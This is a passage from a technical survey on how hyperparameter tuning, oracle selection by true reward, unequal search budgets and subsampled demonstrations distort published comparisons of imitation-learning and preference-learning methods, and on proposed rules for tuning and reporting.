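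The researchers conclude that rankings transfer poorly between sources of demonstrations, as *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* had found for design choices. But the low agreement between rankings could come from the tasks as much as from the demonstrators, because the datasets from each source mostly share one type of task. All eight scripted datasets are from PointMaze, all six planner-and-policy datasets are from AntMaze, and 28 of the 32 datasets from trained policies are from MuJoCo.

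The Adroit results give a cleaner comparison because each hand task has recordings from several sources. On the door task, ACT scored 0.52 with human recordings and DT scored 0.04. With the cloned recordings, which mix the original demonstrations with a cloned policy's attempts, ACT scored 0.06 and DT scored 1.23. Both scored about 1.04 with recordings from a trained policy. Changing the data source can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods on the same task, though one task isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

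### The true reward still chooses the settings

Both versions of Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison openly tuned on environment return, as did *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. *JumpStart* doesn't name the objective of its search program, but its researchers scored every policy by return, and the detailed results in its appendix average the quarter of configurations with the highest returns. The reported results therefore depend on the true reward, whatever the program optimised.

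Two hundred trials with 100 episodes each make 20,000 scored episodes for one method on one dataset, which is a large amount of reward information. The methods themselves learn without running a policy in the environment, and the imitation methods also ignore the recorded rewards. Someone who could run and score 20,000 episodes could instead use ordinary reinforcement learning, for example.

Equal budgets can widen the gap between published scores and the scores a user can achieve. Under the normal approximation, oracle selection beats selection by a proxy with correlation r by (1 − r) · s · k(N). With r = 0.3 and a standard deviation s of 0.15, the difference is 0.12 for five tries and 0.29 for 200. Giving a neglected baseline 200 tries instead of five makes the comparison fairer, but it also increases the part of the baseline's score that depends on knowing the reward.

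The effect on rankings may be just as important, because choosing settings by return still favours methods whose good settings are rare, even when every method gets the same search budget. Hussenot and colleagues' adversarial method lost its whole lead over BC on the Gym robots when both used settings borrowed from other tasks. GAIL's lead in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's 2023 results may be more robust, since one configuration had to work on four different robots. Arulkumaran and Lillrank did not test that lead with settings chosen by a proxy, and they list the use of proxies as an open question.

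One experiment in *JumpStart* roughly estimates what a user can achieve without tuning on the new task. For each of six methods, the researchers took the best 10% of trials from other datasets and used the median value of each setting as a new default. On 25 held-out datasets, the standard defaults had an IQM of 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and the fully tuned policies 0.93, so the new defaults recovered half of the benefit of tuning.

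The remaining 0.23 is an imperfect estimate of the leak. Five of the six methods use recorded rewards, so the average is weak evidence about pure imitation. The researchers also seem to have left out individual datasets rather than whole robots. If so, the default for one Humanoid dataset could draw on another Humanoid dataset, making transfer look easier than it would be for a new task. But a good proxy might recover more than borrowed settings do, as one did for Hussenot and colleagues.

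The study also includes a program that recommends three methods for a new dataset. Its list included the best method for 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for a list of the three methods with the highest average scores. A user would still have to try all three and be able to tell which did best. The program uses statistics about the recorded returns, which an imitation learner may not have, although it remained effective when half of its inputs were missing.

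An earlier study that *JumpStart* cites did address selection. It trained 2,560 offline policies and found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank them without running them. This method estimates a policy's return from recorded rewards, so it suits offline reinforcement learning better than imitation learning. *JumpStart* describes such selection as a different problem from its own, which was to compare methods after adequate tuning. Its researchers released every trained policy, so others could select among the same policies with a reward-free proxy and measure how much the rankings change, without retraining.

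## Claimed gains that shrank against better-tuned baselines

Large comparisons such as *JumpStart*, in which BC rose from near the bottom of earlier leaderboards to the middle, test many methods at once. Researchers can also retest a single published claim by tuning its baseline more carefully and checking whether the gain remains. This makes it easier to look for the cause of a weak baseline, but it can't show how common weak baselines are, because people retest claims they already doubt. A retest that confirmed the original result would probably also get less attention.

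### ValueDICE's claim to beat behavioural cloning

The most thorough re-examination in imitation learning is of ValueDICE, an adversarial method. Adversarial methods normally need fresh state-action pairs from the learner, but Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removed these from the objective.

They started from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's pairs. One standard form of it contains the average of a learned function x over the learner's pairs. They replaced x(s, a) with ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′), where ν is another learned function, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the learner's next state and action. Over an episode, the discounted terms cancel:

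(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + … = ν₀

Only the value at the start remains, so ValueDICE can in principle learn offline, from demonstrations alone.

The main experiments still let the learner interact with the environment. With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) on every MuJoCo task except Walker2d. Behavioral cloning (BC) usually fell short of the expert with one trajectory but could match it with ten. In an offline comparison in an appendix, also with one trajectory, ValueDICE outperformed BC.

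Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson applied orthogonal regularisation to their behavioural cloning baseline at the same strength as to ValueDICE's policy network. This penalty discourages a network's units from duplicating one another.

### Why the two methods can have the same solution

In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) doubted the offline result because of a theorem that no offline imitation algorithm can do much better than BC in the worst case. An algorithm could still beat BC on particular tasks, so the theorem alone doesn't refute the result. They argue that walking robots resemble the worst case, since one wrong action can cause a fall, after which the robot gets no more reward. This argument fits poorly with their later explanation that BC does well on these robots because the simulator is almost deterministic.

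Their main argument is that the offline objective contains only states from the expert's recording, so it gives no guidance about what to do in any other state. BC has the same limitation.

The connection is clearest when the discount factor is 0. The objective is then

J = log(average of e^ν over the recorded pairs) − average of ν over the policy's actions in the recorded states

Training adjusts ν to make J small and the policy to make J large. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of taking an unrecorded action in one of 1,000 recorded states. That action appears only in the second average. Setting its ν to 1,000,000 and all other values to 0 gives J = −100, and a larger ν would lower J further. If the policy always takes the recorded action, J can't fall below 0. The best policy therefore copies the expert's action in every recorded state, which is BC's solution. (The published derivation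 has sums where these averages belong, but the conclusion holds.)

Li, Xu and colleagues could not extend the proof to ValueDICE's usual discount factor of 0.99. They proved a similar result for a related method, which minimises the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's state-action frequencies. That method's only optimum is BC's policy, given one trajectory, a finite number of states and random actions in unrecorded states. The theory therefore shows only that ValueDICE can reduce to BC offline.

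Two experiments support the connection between ValueDICE and behavioural cloning (BC). ValueDICE with a discount factor of 0 could still beat unregularised BC, so its advantage did not depend on looking ahead. The two methods also looked closely related when the researchers compared them on BC's loss, the squared error in predicting the expert's actions.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) had reached a compatible conclusion by a different argument in *Of Moments and Matching*. They proved that for one broad class of offline methods, which includes BC and ValueDICE, the shortfall from the expert can grow with the square of the episode length. For methods that practise in the environment and match the expert's rewards, it grows only in proportion to the length. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which ValueDICE did worse than BC on several benchmark tasks.

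### Behavioural cloning with weight decay

If the two methods can have the same solution, something else must explain why ValueDICE outperformed BC. In the learning curves, BC did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore added weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared network weights.

They tested this on MuJoCo walking and running robots, with one complete expert trajectory and five seeds. A small amount of weight decay brought BC level with ValueDICE and close to the expert. ValueDICE performed poorly without its orthogonal regularisation. They published learning curves instead of a table of scores, so they give no exact figure for the remaining gap.

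Besides the weight decay, the baseline's network also changed. The original BC network predicted both an average action and how much to vary it, using shared hidden layers. Li, Xu and colleagues found that this version performed very badly and replaced it with a network that outputs a single action. They acknowledge that the original design was meant to be fair, because ValueDICE's policy also varies its actions.

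In the new code, BC's network still lost to ValueDICE until weight decay was added. But the original BC already had orthogonal regularisation, and the paper doesn't test whether adding weight decay to the original network would have closed the gap. Weak regularisation was clearly part of the problem, but it is unknown how much the network design contributed. The case also shows that using the same regulariser at the same strength for two methods does not necessarily tune them equally well.

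The role of the search budget is also unclear, because neither paper reports how many settings its researchers tried for BC. Li, Xu and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the weight decay strength. If they chose it by environment return, part of BC's recovery comes from oracle selection.

One way to stabilise BC without using the reward is to keep a running average of the network's weights during training. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports that this steadied BC on several simulated robots and never made the cloned policy substantially worse, though cloning still did not fully work on HalfCheetah.

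Behavioural cloning (BC) also did not reach near-expert performance in every study that used complete trajectories. It did poorly with five trajectories in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison, and with one in Yang and colleagues' study. Differences in the experts, networks or regularisation could explain this, but nobody seems to have tested which one does.

### Where ValueDICE failed

Li, Xu and colleagues also re-examined ValueDICE's advantage over DAC in learning speed. On many MuJoCo tasks, ValueDICE needed only about 50,000 steps of practice, compared with 3 million for GAIL. They reproduced the fast learning with one complete trajectory, but found that ValueDICE's learning curves looked much the same with and without practice. Its speed therefore seems to have come from behaving like BC, which needs no practice.

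ValueDICE and DAC then each received ten trajectories containing only every 20th step. ValueDICE failed, even though it could interact with the environment, while DAC still worked. Both methods came from the same public code and used the same data, so a weak implementation of one is unlikely to explain the difference.

They suspect the cause is that ValueDICE lacks a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value network that many reinforcement learning algorithms use for stability. They did not test this by adding one.

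Two papers that propose competing methods report other weaknesses in ValueDICE. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) trained ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with four types of demonstration and found that it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that ValueDICE's gradient estimates are biased and that mixing in the learner's past experience changes the original problem. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson had already disclosed the bias, found that the simple estimate worked well enough, and argued that the mixing leaves the best policy unchanged.

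They do not seem to have published a reply to the re-examination. Its conclusions are fairly mild. Li, Xu and colleagues state that their results do not mean that ValueDICE is weaker than BC, and that ValueDICE's ideas remain useful.

### Subsampled demonstrations

Subsampling, which means keeping only every n-th step of a demonstration, has been common since GAIL. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher picks a random starting point among the first 20 steps and keeps every 20th step from there. This reduces a demonstration of about 1,000 steps to about 50.

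Subsampling the expert's recordings hurts BC more than it hurts most adversarial methods. In a deterministic simulator, a policy that starts where the expert started and copies each recorded action will retrace the expert's whole path, so errors never begin to compound. Benchmark runs come close to this because the robots start from a narrow range of positions. Subsampling removes the 19 steps after each one it keeps, so BC has to produce actions in states missing from its training data.

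According to theory cited by Li, Xu and colleagues, BC's worst-case shortfall in tasks with finitely many states grows with the square of the episode length if the environment is random, but only in proportion to the length if the environment is deterministic and the trajectories are complete. Adversarial methods can try out actions in the stretches that subsampling removes and learn which ones lead back to the recorded states, so subsampling usually has little effect on their performance.

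Subsampling can create a large gap between behavioral cloning (BC) and an adversarial method without any difference in tuning. A user who records an expert normally has all the steps and no reason to discard 95% of them. Arulkumaran and Lillrank kept every step, which helps BC. A benchmark that subsamples measures how well methods cope with missing steps, so its results don't show how they would compare on the full recordings.

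There is still a case for subsampling expert trajectories. If BC can nearly match the expert from one complete trajectory, the task is too easy to separate good methods from adequate ones. Subsampling makes it harder, and here it revealed a failure of ValueDICE that did not appear with complete trajectories. Li, Xu and colleagues also consider non-consecutive data common in practice. Subsampling loses less information than it might seem to, because neighbouring steps are often nearly identical.

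But subsampling makes a task hard in a way that specifically disadvantages one family of methods. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest harder benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states. These would also make BC's errors compound, but under conditions a user might face in practice.

### Reward models learned from preferences

A similar pattern appears in work that learns a reward from comparisons. People watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and a network learns rewards that make the preferred clips score higher. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers the first clip is e^A / (e^A + e^B), where A and B are the clips' total learned rewards. If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is 0.73. In the offline version, a standard algorithm then trains a policy on recorded data using the learned reward.

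The simplest reward model scores each state-action pair separately. Preference Transformer uses a much larger network that takes the order of events into account, and its developers reported that it did better than the simple model. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) proposed IPL, which needs no separate reward model. They copied the earlier methods' published scores into their table, but also built and tuned their own version of the simple model.

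The datasets contain recordings of the simulated robots Hopper and Walker, and of a robot arm lifting a block or moving a can. People provided the preferences. All scores are normalised so that 100 is roughly expert level, or full success on the arm tasks.

| Dataset | Simple model, published | Simple model, re-implemented | Preference Transformer, published | IPL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
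| Hopper, replay | 11.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 83.1 |
| Hopper, expert mix | 57.8 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| Walker, replay | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 | 73.1 |
| Walker, expert mix | 108.3 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 | 107.8 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 84.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| Lift, several operators | 91.0 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 68.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
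| Can, several operators | 47.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| Average | 67.6 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

The re-implemented model beat its published scores on six of eight datasets. Preference Transformer had originally led the simple model by 11.6 points on average, but it trailed the re-implementation by about 4.5. Both figures depend heavily on Hopper. Without the Hopper replay dataset, the original lead was 2.8 points, and the two Hopper datasets account for about four fifths of the simple model's improvement. The re-implemented model's scores on the replay dataset also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 over five seeds.

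Hejna and Sadigh attribute the improvement to careful tuning of the reward model and to data augmentation (training on random sections of the clips). They did not test these separately for the simple model. For IPL, augmentation added between 1.4 and 4.4 points on the four datasets where they tested it. A similar gain for the simple model would explain only a small part of its 58.6-point rise on Hopper replay. Most of that rise probably came from tuning or some difference in the code.

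The new comparison is also uneven, because Hejna and Sadigh did not retune Preference Transformer, and their augmentation doesn't work with models like it that depend on the order of events. Preference Transformer might regain its lead if it were tuned as carefully. Its developers don't seem to have published a reply.

IPL beats the simple model's published scores by 11.6 points on average but trails the re-implemented version by about 4.5, so a paper that had only copied the published scores could have claimed a large gain in performance. IPL scores strictly higher than the re-implementation on only two of the eight datasets, although Hejna and Sadigh count six as equal or better by including near ties. They emphasise that IPL is simpler, has fewer parameters and varies less between seeds, advantages that don't depend on a weak baseline.

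In a second comparison, on five Meta-World robot-arm tasks with four amounts of preference data, IPL scored higher than their simple model in 11 of 20 cases. They reported the peak of each method's average learning curve, which is oracle selection of the stopping time. Both methods benefited from this, so it doesn't obviously favour either.

It is also unclear from the table how much these datasets test the learned reward. The re-implemented model scores slightly higher on average than training on the true reward, and on Walker's expert mix every method in the table scores between 107 and 111. Controls with a constant reward would show whether the preferences mattered there.

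Later work gives only partial support. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested several methods on a different set of Meta-World recordings. The simple model did much worse than the true reward on many tasks, even with 1,000 comparisons, and Preference Transformer did not fix this. OPRL generally improved on the simple model, but only slightly. This suggests that the gains from more complex reward models depend on the data. It doesn't show that better tuning would have closed the gap, because the simple model still performed poorly.

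The same concern extends to language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, warns that researchers who propose a new method may not have fully optimised its baselines. It cites the resources needed to try many configurations and reinforcement learning's sensitivity to its settings. These are plausible reasons for weak baselines, but the survey does not measure how much weak baselines affect published gains.

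## Proposed rules for tuning and reporting

Researchers have proposed separate rules against reward leakage, unequal search budgets and results that depend on lucky random seeds. Most of these rules come from reinforcement learning or image classification and need some adjustment for imitation learning.

| Rule | Source | Main cost | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select by a proxy | Hussenot and colleagues | Extra episodes, lower scores | Leakage through settings and checkpoints | Unequal budgets, seed luck |
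| Tune on other tasks with a known reward | Hussenot and colleagues | Needs similar tasks | Leakage from the test task | Unequal budgets, seed luck |
| Publish a selection rule with each method and label oracle scores | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | A second set of results | Comparisons of oracle scores with proxy scores | Inflation in the oracle scores themselves |
| Give every method the same search budget and report it | Eimer and colleagues | Retuning every baseline | The advantage of extra tries | Leakage, differences in search difficulty |
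| Plot score against budget | Dodge and colleagues | Almost nothing after the search | Dependence on one chosen budget | Leakage |
| Use one setting for all tasks | Patterson and colleagues | Lower scores on some tasks | Gains from tuning to each task | Most leakage |
| Keep tuning and test seeds apart | Eimer and colleagues | Some extra training runs | The winner's curse | Leakage |
| Report the full benchmark, split by type of data | *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* | More tasks to run | Much of the room for picking favourable tasks | Leakage, unequal budgets |

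### Rules against reward leakage

Hussenot and colleagues start from the principle that researchers should choose hyperparameters under the same restrictions that the method's eventual users will face. In imitation learning, this means researchers may run the policies but not look at the reward.

One way to comply is to select by a proxy for the reward. State divergence worked best in the study's experiments, but it needs a sensible measure of the distance between two states. The experiments rescaled each number in the state to a standard deviation of 1 and then used straight-line distance. This doesn't work directly on camera images, which a researcher would first have to convert into a short list of meaningful numbers. The study leaves proxies for images, imperfect demonstrations and partly hidden states as open problems.

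The other way is to tune on tasks that have a known reward and reuse the settings, which spares the user from tuning on each new task. In their experiments, this worked better as the number of source tasks grew. It worked worst on Humanoid and relocate, the hardest tasks in their collections. Stopping training at the time that was best on the source tasks was almost always worse than training to the end. Someone who reuses settings can therefore either choose a checkpoint with a proxy or keep the last one.

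Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the designers of a method responsible for specifying how to select its settings. They argue that every selection rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data, and that choosing this assumption is a central part of the problem. They compared three rules on image datasets made up of several domains, which are groups of images that differ in some systematic way. For one of these datasets, Colored MNIST, the table shows the accuracy of ordinary training and of IRM, a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain.

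| Images used for selection | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's 11.7-point lead on Colored MNIST under oracle selection disappears under the first rule. On the six other datasets, IRM trails ordinary training by 1.8 points on average even with an oracle, so its slight overall lead under oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites the same loss of the lead and calls selection on the test environment unrealistic. One of its alternatives is to reserve a separate environment only for selection. An imitation researcher could set aside one robot for tuning and report results only on the others.

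In imitation learning, a published selection rule might be to train 25 configurations, run each final policy for ten episodes and keep the one with the lowest state divergence. Following this rule requires only demonstrations and a simulator. The reward can still leak into the rule's design, for example if the designers try five proxies on the test tasks and recommend the one that gives the highest return. They can avoid this by developing the rule on different tasks.

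Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also want researchers to label oracle results and limit how often they consult the test data. Besides their cap of 20 evaluations, they suggest adding random noise to each score before the researcher sees it, a technique from differential privacy. They point out that a tight cap can also make an oracle score too low, because the search can consider fewer configurations.

### Rules against unequal budgets

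Eimer and colleagues propose giving every method in a comparison, including the baselines, the same tuning budget. If two methods share a hyperparameter, the search should cover the same range for both. Researchers who reuse published settings should report the source and how the settings were tuned. Their 17-item checklist covers these points and calls for an explanation of any exception. *JumpStart* recommends similar disclosures, plus a list of the hyperparameters that affect performance most.

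Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning by evaluation reward, which would be oracle selection in imitation learning. Imitation researchers need to substitute a proxy for that reward but can follow the other steps of the procedure. The checklist already has an entry for the measure that the search optimised, so readers could see the leak in a completed copy.

A tuning budget also needs a clear unit. Eimer and colleagues describe searches of 16 and 64 "full algorithm runs", with five tuning seeds. The main text doesn't make clear whether training one configuration with five seeds counts as one run or five, so the total amount of training could differ by a factor of five. Stating both the number of configurations and the number of training runs avoids this ambiguity.

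An equal budget can still favour one method if the best method changes with the size of the budget, which is the reason to plot the budget curves that Dodge and colleagues proposed. If a method's curve is still rising steeply at the last trial, the budget was probably too small for that method. For imitation learning, the curve should show the return of the configuration selected by the proxy at each budget, because plotting the highest return found would amount to oracle selection.

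Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one setting of each algorithm for the whole benchmark instead of tuning on each task. Before averaging across tasks, they replace each score with the fraction of runs on that task that did worse, counting runs by every algorithm with every setting. A run that outperforms a quarter of them gets 0.25. Because this conversion depends only on rank, it would also work for proxies such as state divergence, whose typical values differ between robots. However, adding another algorithm to the comparison changes the converted scores and could change which setting wins.

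Choosing one shared setting takes much less computation than tuning on each task separately. With 50 settings and six tasks, separate tuning with 30 runs per setting takes 9,000 runs for one algorithm. Choosing a shared setting with three runs per setting on each task takes 900 runs, and retesting it 100 times on every task adds 600, for a total of 1,500.

This rule reduces leakage without removing it, because the reward of each test task still counts towards the choice. Researchers could reduce it further by choosing the setting on five tasks, scoring it on the sixth and repeating this for each task. They could reuse the original search and would need to retest at most six settings. The choice may be unreliable with so few tasks, as Patterson and colleagues found when they tuned on only two.

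### Rules against lucky seeds

Eimer and colleagues advise researchers to fix two lists of seeds in advance, tune on one, report results only from the other, and publish both lists. This usually adds little computation. A search of 50 configurations with three seeds each takes 150 runs, so retraining the best configuration with 20 new seeds requires 13% more runs. Researchers should then report all 20 runs, including any that failed, with a confidence interval.

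The same checklist recommends at least five tuning seeds. This advice has weaker support, since test scores in the accompanying experiments generally got worse with more than three. The number of tuning seeds also matters less to readers once a paper reports retest scores.

Confidence intervals from test seeds show how much the chosen configuration's results vary, but they don't account for the chance that another search would have chosen a different configuration. Repeating the whole study, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, captures this variation but takes a lot of compute. They trained 45,900 networks in total. A laboratory limited to 51 trials could run three independent searches of 17. It would probably find slightly worse settings but would learn how much the result depends on the search.

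### Rules for choosing and reporting benchmarks

*JumpStart* recommends using as many datasets as practical, listing all of them and giving separate results for data from people, scripts, planners and trained policies. This makes it harder to hide a favourable selection, but readers still can't tell whether researchers tried other datasets and left them out. Patterson and colleagues note that picking tasks after running the algorithms biases the results towards tasks with higher performance. Fixing the list before the first comparison would prevent this bias.

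*JumpStart* also warns against copying baseline scores from earlier papers unless the environment version, checkpoint rule, number of test episodes and normalisation all match. Normalisation alone can make a large difference. D4RL uses a fixed expert return for each environment, whereas *JumpStart* treats each dataset's average return as the expert level. Suppose a random policy earns 0, the fixed expert earns 3,000 and the recordings in a mediocre dataset average 1,200. A policy that earns 1,500 then scores 0.50 on D4RL's scale and 1.25 on *JumpStart*'s.

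### Objections to equal budgets

Methods given the same number of trials can still use very different amounts of computing. Suppose behavioural cloning trains in ten minutes and an adversarial method takes five hours. With 30 trials each, the adversarial method uses 30 times as much computing. If each method gets 150 hours instead, the adversarial method still has 30 trials but behavioural cloning has 900. Under the normal approximation, the expected best score for behavioural cloning rises from 2.04 to 3.21 standard deviations above its mean score, though a real search would probably reach a ceiling first.

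Neither a budget set in trials nor one set in running time is neutral. Eimer and colleagues allow budgets in running time as long as the hardware is comparable. *JumpStart* gave most methods about the same number of trials but let training length vary, from 50 passes through the data for behavioural cloning to 300 for VQ-BeT. It used a small pilot to find the shortest length at which each method's returns stopped improving. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare fully trained policies, but it favours slow methods if the user is short of computing time.

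The best unit for measuring a tuning budget depends on what is scarce for the intended user. This is probably computing time for someone with a simulator, and more likely supervised trials for someone with a physical robot. Researchers can choose one unit for the main comparison and report the others as well, and they can plot the same runs against both trials and hours without further experiments. Giving each method the same number of trials is a sensible default, but it doesn't show that the methods have been tuned equally well.

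### Objections to proxy selection

A proxy can favour a method that trains on a similar objective. Action error favours behavioural cloning for this reason, and state divergence might favour PWIL because both are based on the Wasserstein distance.

A proxy is most dangerous when researchers use it to decide which method wins. If they use it only to choose settings within each method and then compare true returns, a low proxy value doesn't help a method unless the chosen policy also earns a high return. A close match between the proxy and a method's training objective can even hurt that method. For example, a cloned policy that has memorised its demonstrations has a very low action error on them but may perform badly elsewhere.

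A related problem arises when each method has its own selection rule, as in the tests of SOIL-TDM and TDIL. Researchers can report two proxy scores for each method, one using the rule its designers recommend and one using a common rule such as state divergence. If the methods rank differently under the two rules, the advantage comes at least partly from the selection rule.

### The cost for small laboratories

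The *JumpStart* study used about six GPU hours per policy. At that rate, comparing four methods on ten datasets with 200 trials each would take about 48,000 GPU hours. With 25 trials, the low end of the range the study recommends, it would take about 6,000 GPU hours, or a month on eight GPUs. Many laboratories could not run even the smaller search for every paper.

Automatic search tools can reduce the compute that tuning needs. Eimer and colleagues gave the search program DEHB a budget of 16 runs on three simulated robots and three Procgen games. Its average rank was slightly better than that of the published settings, at 1.3 against 1.7 for the robots and 1.7 against 2 for the games, where 1 is best. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because each group had only three tasks.

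Laboratories can also reuse published searches. *JumpStart* presents its released policies partly as strong baselines for early tests of new ideas. It describes its improved default settings as starting points that don't replace tuning when an accurate comparison matters.

A researcher who reuses a published search for a baseline should cut it down to the new method's number of trials, because a baseline with 200 trials has an unfair advantage over a new method with 25. If the records preserve the order of the trials, the first 25 would be a fairer match than a random 25, because the search program used earlier results to choose later configurations. The researcher should also select among the baseline's policies with the same proxy as for the new method, instead of taking the published best scores.

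Disclosing how methods were tuned takes little effort. A laboratory that tried ten configurations of its own method and used default settings for the baselines can say so and limit its claims accordingly. Its results may still show that the new method works, though they can't show that it outperforms a tuned baseline.

### What conferences and benchmarks require

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers that don't include its checklist. The 2026 version covers three relevant points:

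- Authors must state whether the paper gives the hyperparameters and explains how they chose them.
- They must state whether it reports error bars or significance tests. The guidelines ask them to explain which sources of variation these cover.
- They must state whether it reports the computing used. The guidelines also ask whether the whole project needed more than the paper reports, for example because of failed experiments.

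Authors may answer "No" if they give a good reason, such as the amount of compute needed for error bars. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language technology conferences, has a checklist with more detailed guidelines on selection. It asks authors to report the results of their hyperparameter searches, including abandoned ones, and to name the data they used to choose the settings. Authors should also state whether each result is a single run, an average or a maximum, and should not tune on the evaluation data except in special circumstances. The checklist draws on earlier work by Dodge and colleagues, and suggests their expected-best-score measure as one way to report results.

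In its *Reproducibility Checklist*, the 2021 language technology conference NAACL asked for the validation score for each reported test score, and ACL Rolling Review still recommends this. The equivalent in imitation learning would be to report the score from the hyperparameter search next to the score on fresh seeds. Readers could then see how much of the search score was luck.

Neither the NeurIPS checklist nor the ACL Rolling Review checklist requires equal search budgets or separate tuning and test seeds. The ACL warning about evaluation data is the closest to a rule against leakage, but it refers to datasets, and an imitation learning researcher who tunes by return in the test simulator may not think of that as tuning on a dataset. A paper that picks the best of 200 configurations by environment return could satisfy the NeurIPS item on hyperparameters by reporting it. The checklists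 therefore make leakage easier to detect but don't prevent it.

The developers of D4RL and RL Unplugged, two collections of offline datasets, proposed a stricter procedure in which researchers tune on only some of the tasks, according to Hussenot and colleagues. The original D4RL code is no longer actively maintained, and many of its datasets now have new versions in a collection called Minari. The *JumpStart* website accepts results from other researchers and stores the policies, settings and evaluation details behind each entry.

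### An example disclosure table

In this invented example, researchers compare a new adversarial method, A, with behavioural cloning, B, on four simulated robots. One training run takes three hours for A and 12 minutes for B. The researchers report normalised scores averaged over the robots, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Item | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10 complete trajectories per robot | Same |
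| Episode length | Always 1,000 steps | Same |
| Hyperparameters searched | 9 | 5 |
| Source of the search ranges | Pilot on a fifth robot, judged by return | Published search |
| Search budget | 50 random configurations per robot | Same |
| Tuning seeds | 0, 1, 2 | Same |
| Test seeds | 100 to 119 | Same |
| Checkpoint | Last | Last |
| Proxy | State divergence over 10 episodes | Same |
| Training runs: search, final tests, pilot | 600, 160, 120 | 600, 160, 0 |
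| Total GPU hours | 2,640 | 152 |
| Average score of all configurations | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Oracle selection, tuning seeds | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Oracle selection, test seeds | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.90) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| **Proxy selection, test seeds** | **0.68 (0.63 to 0.73)** | **0.76 (0.74 to 0.78)** |

If a paper reported only the oracle scores from the tuning seeds, A would lead by 0.11. With fresh seeds, the lead falls to 0.07. With proxy selection, B leads by 0.08, so B is the better choice for someone who has only the demonstrations and this proxy.

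Comparing each method's selected score with its average over all configurations shows how much the method depends on the selector. Oracle selection raises A's score by 0.36 over the average, and the proxy achieves half of that gain. For B, the oracle adds only 0.11, and the proxy achieves almost three quarters of it. A's designers could therefore reasonably claim that their method has more potential and needs a better selection rule.

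The other rows qualify the result. A used 17 times as much compute as B, and its search ranges came from a pilot that used the true reward of another robot. The researchers also ran each search only once, so the intervals don't include variation between searches. If they published the scores and proxy values of all 50 configurations, readers could draw smaller samples from them and check how often B would still beat A.
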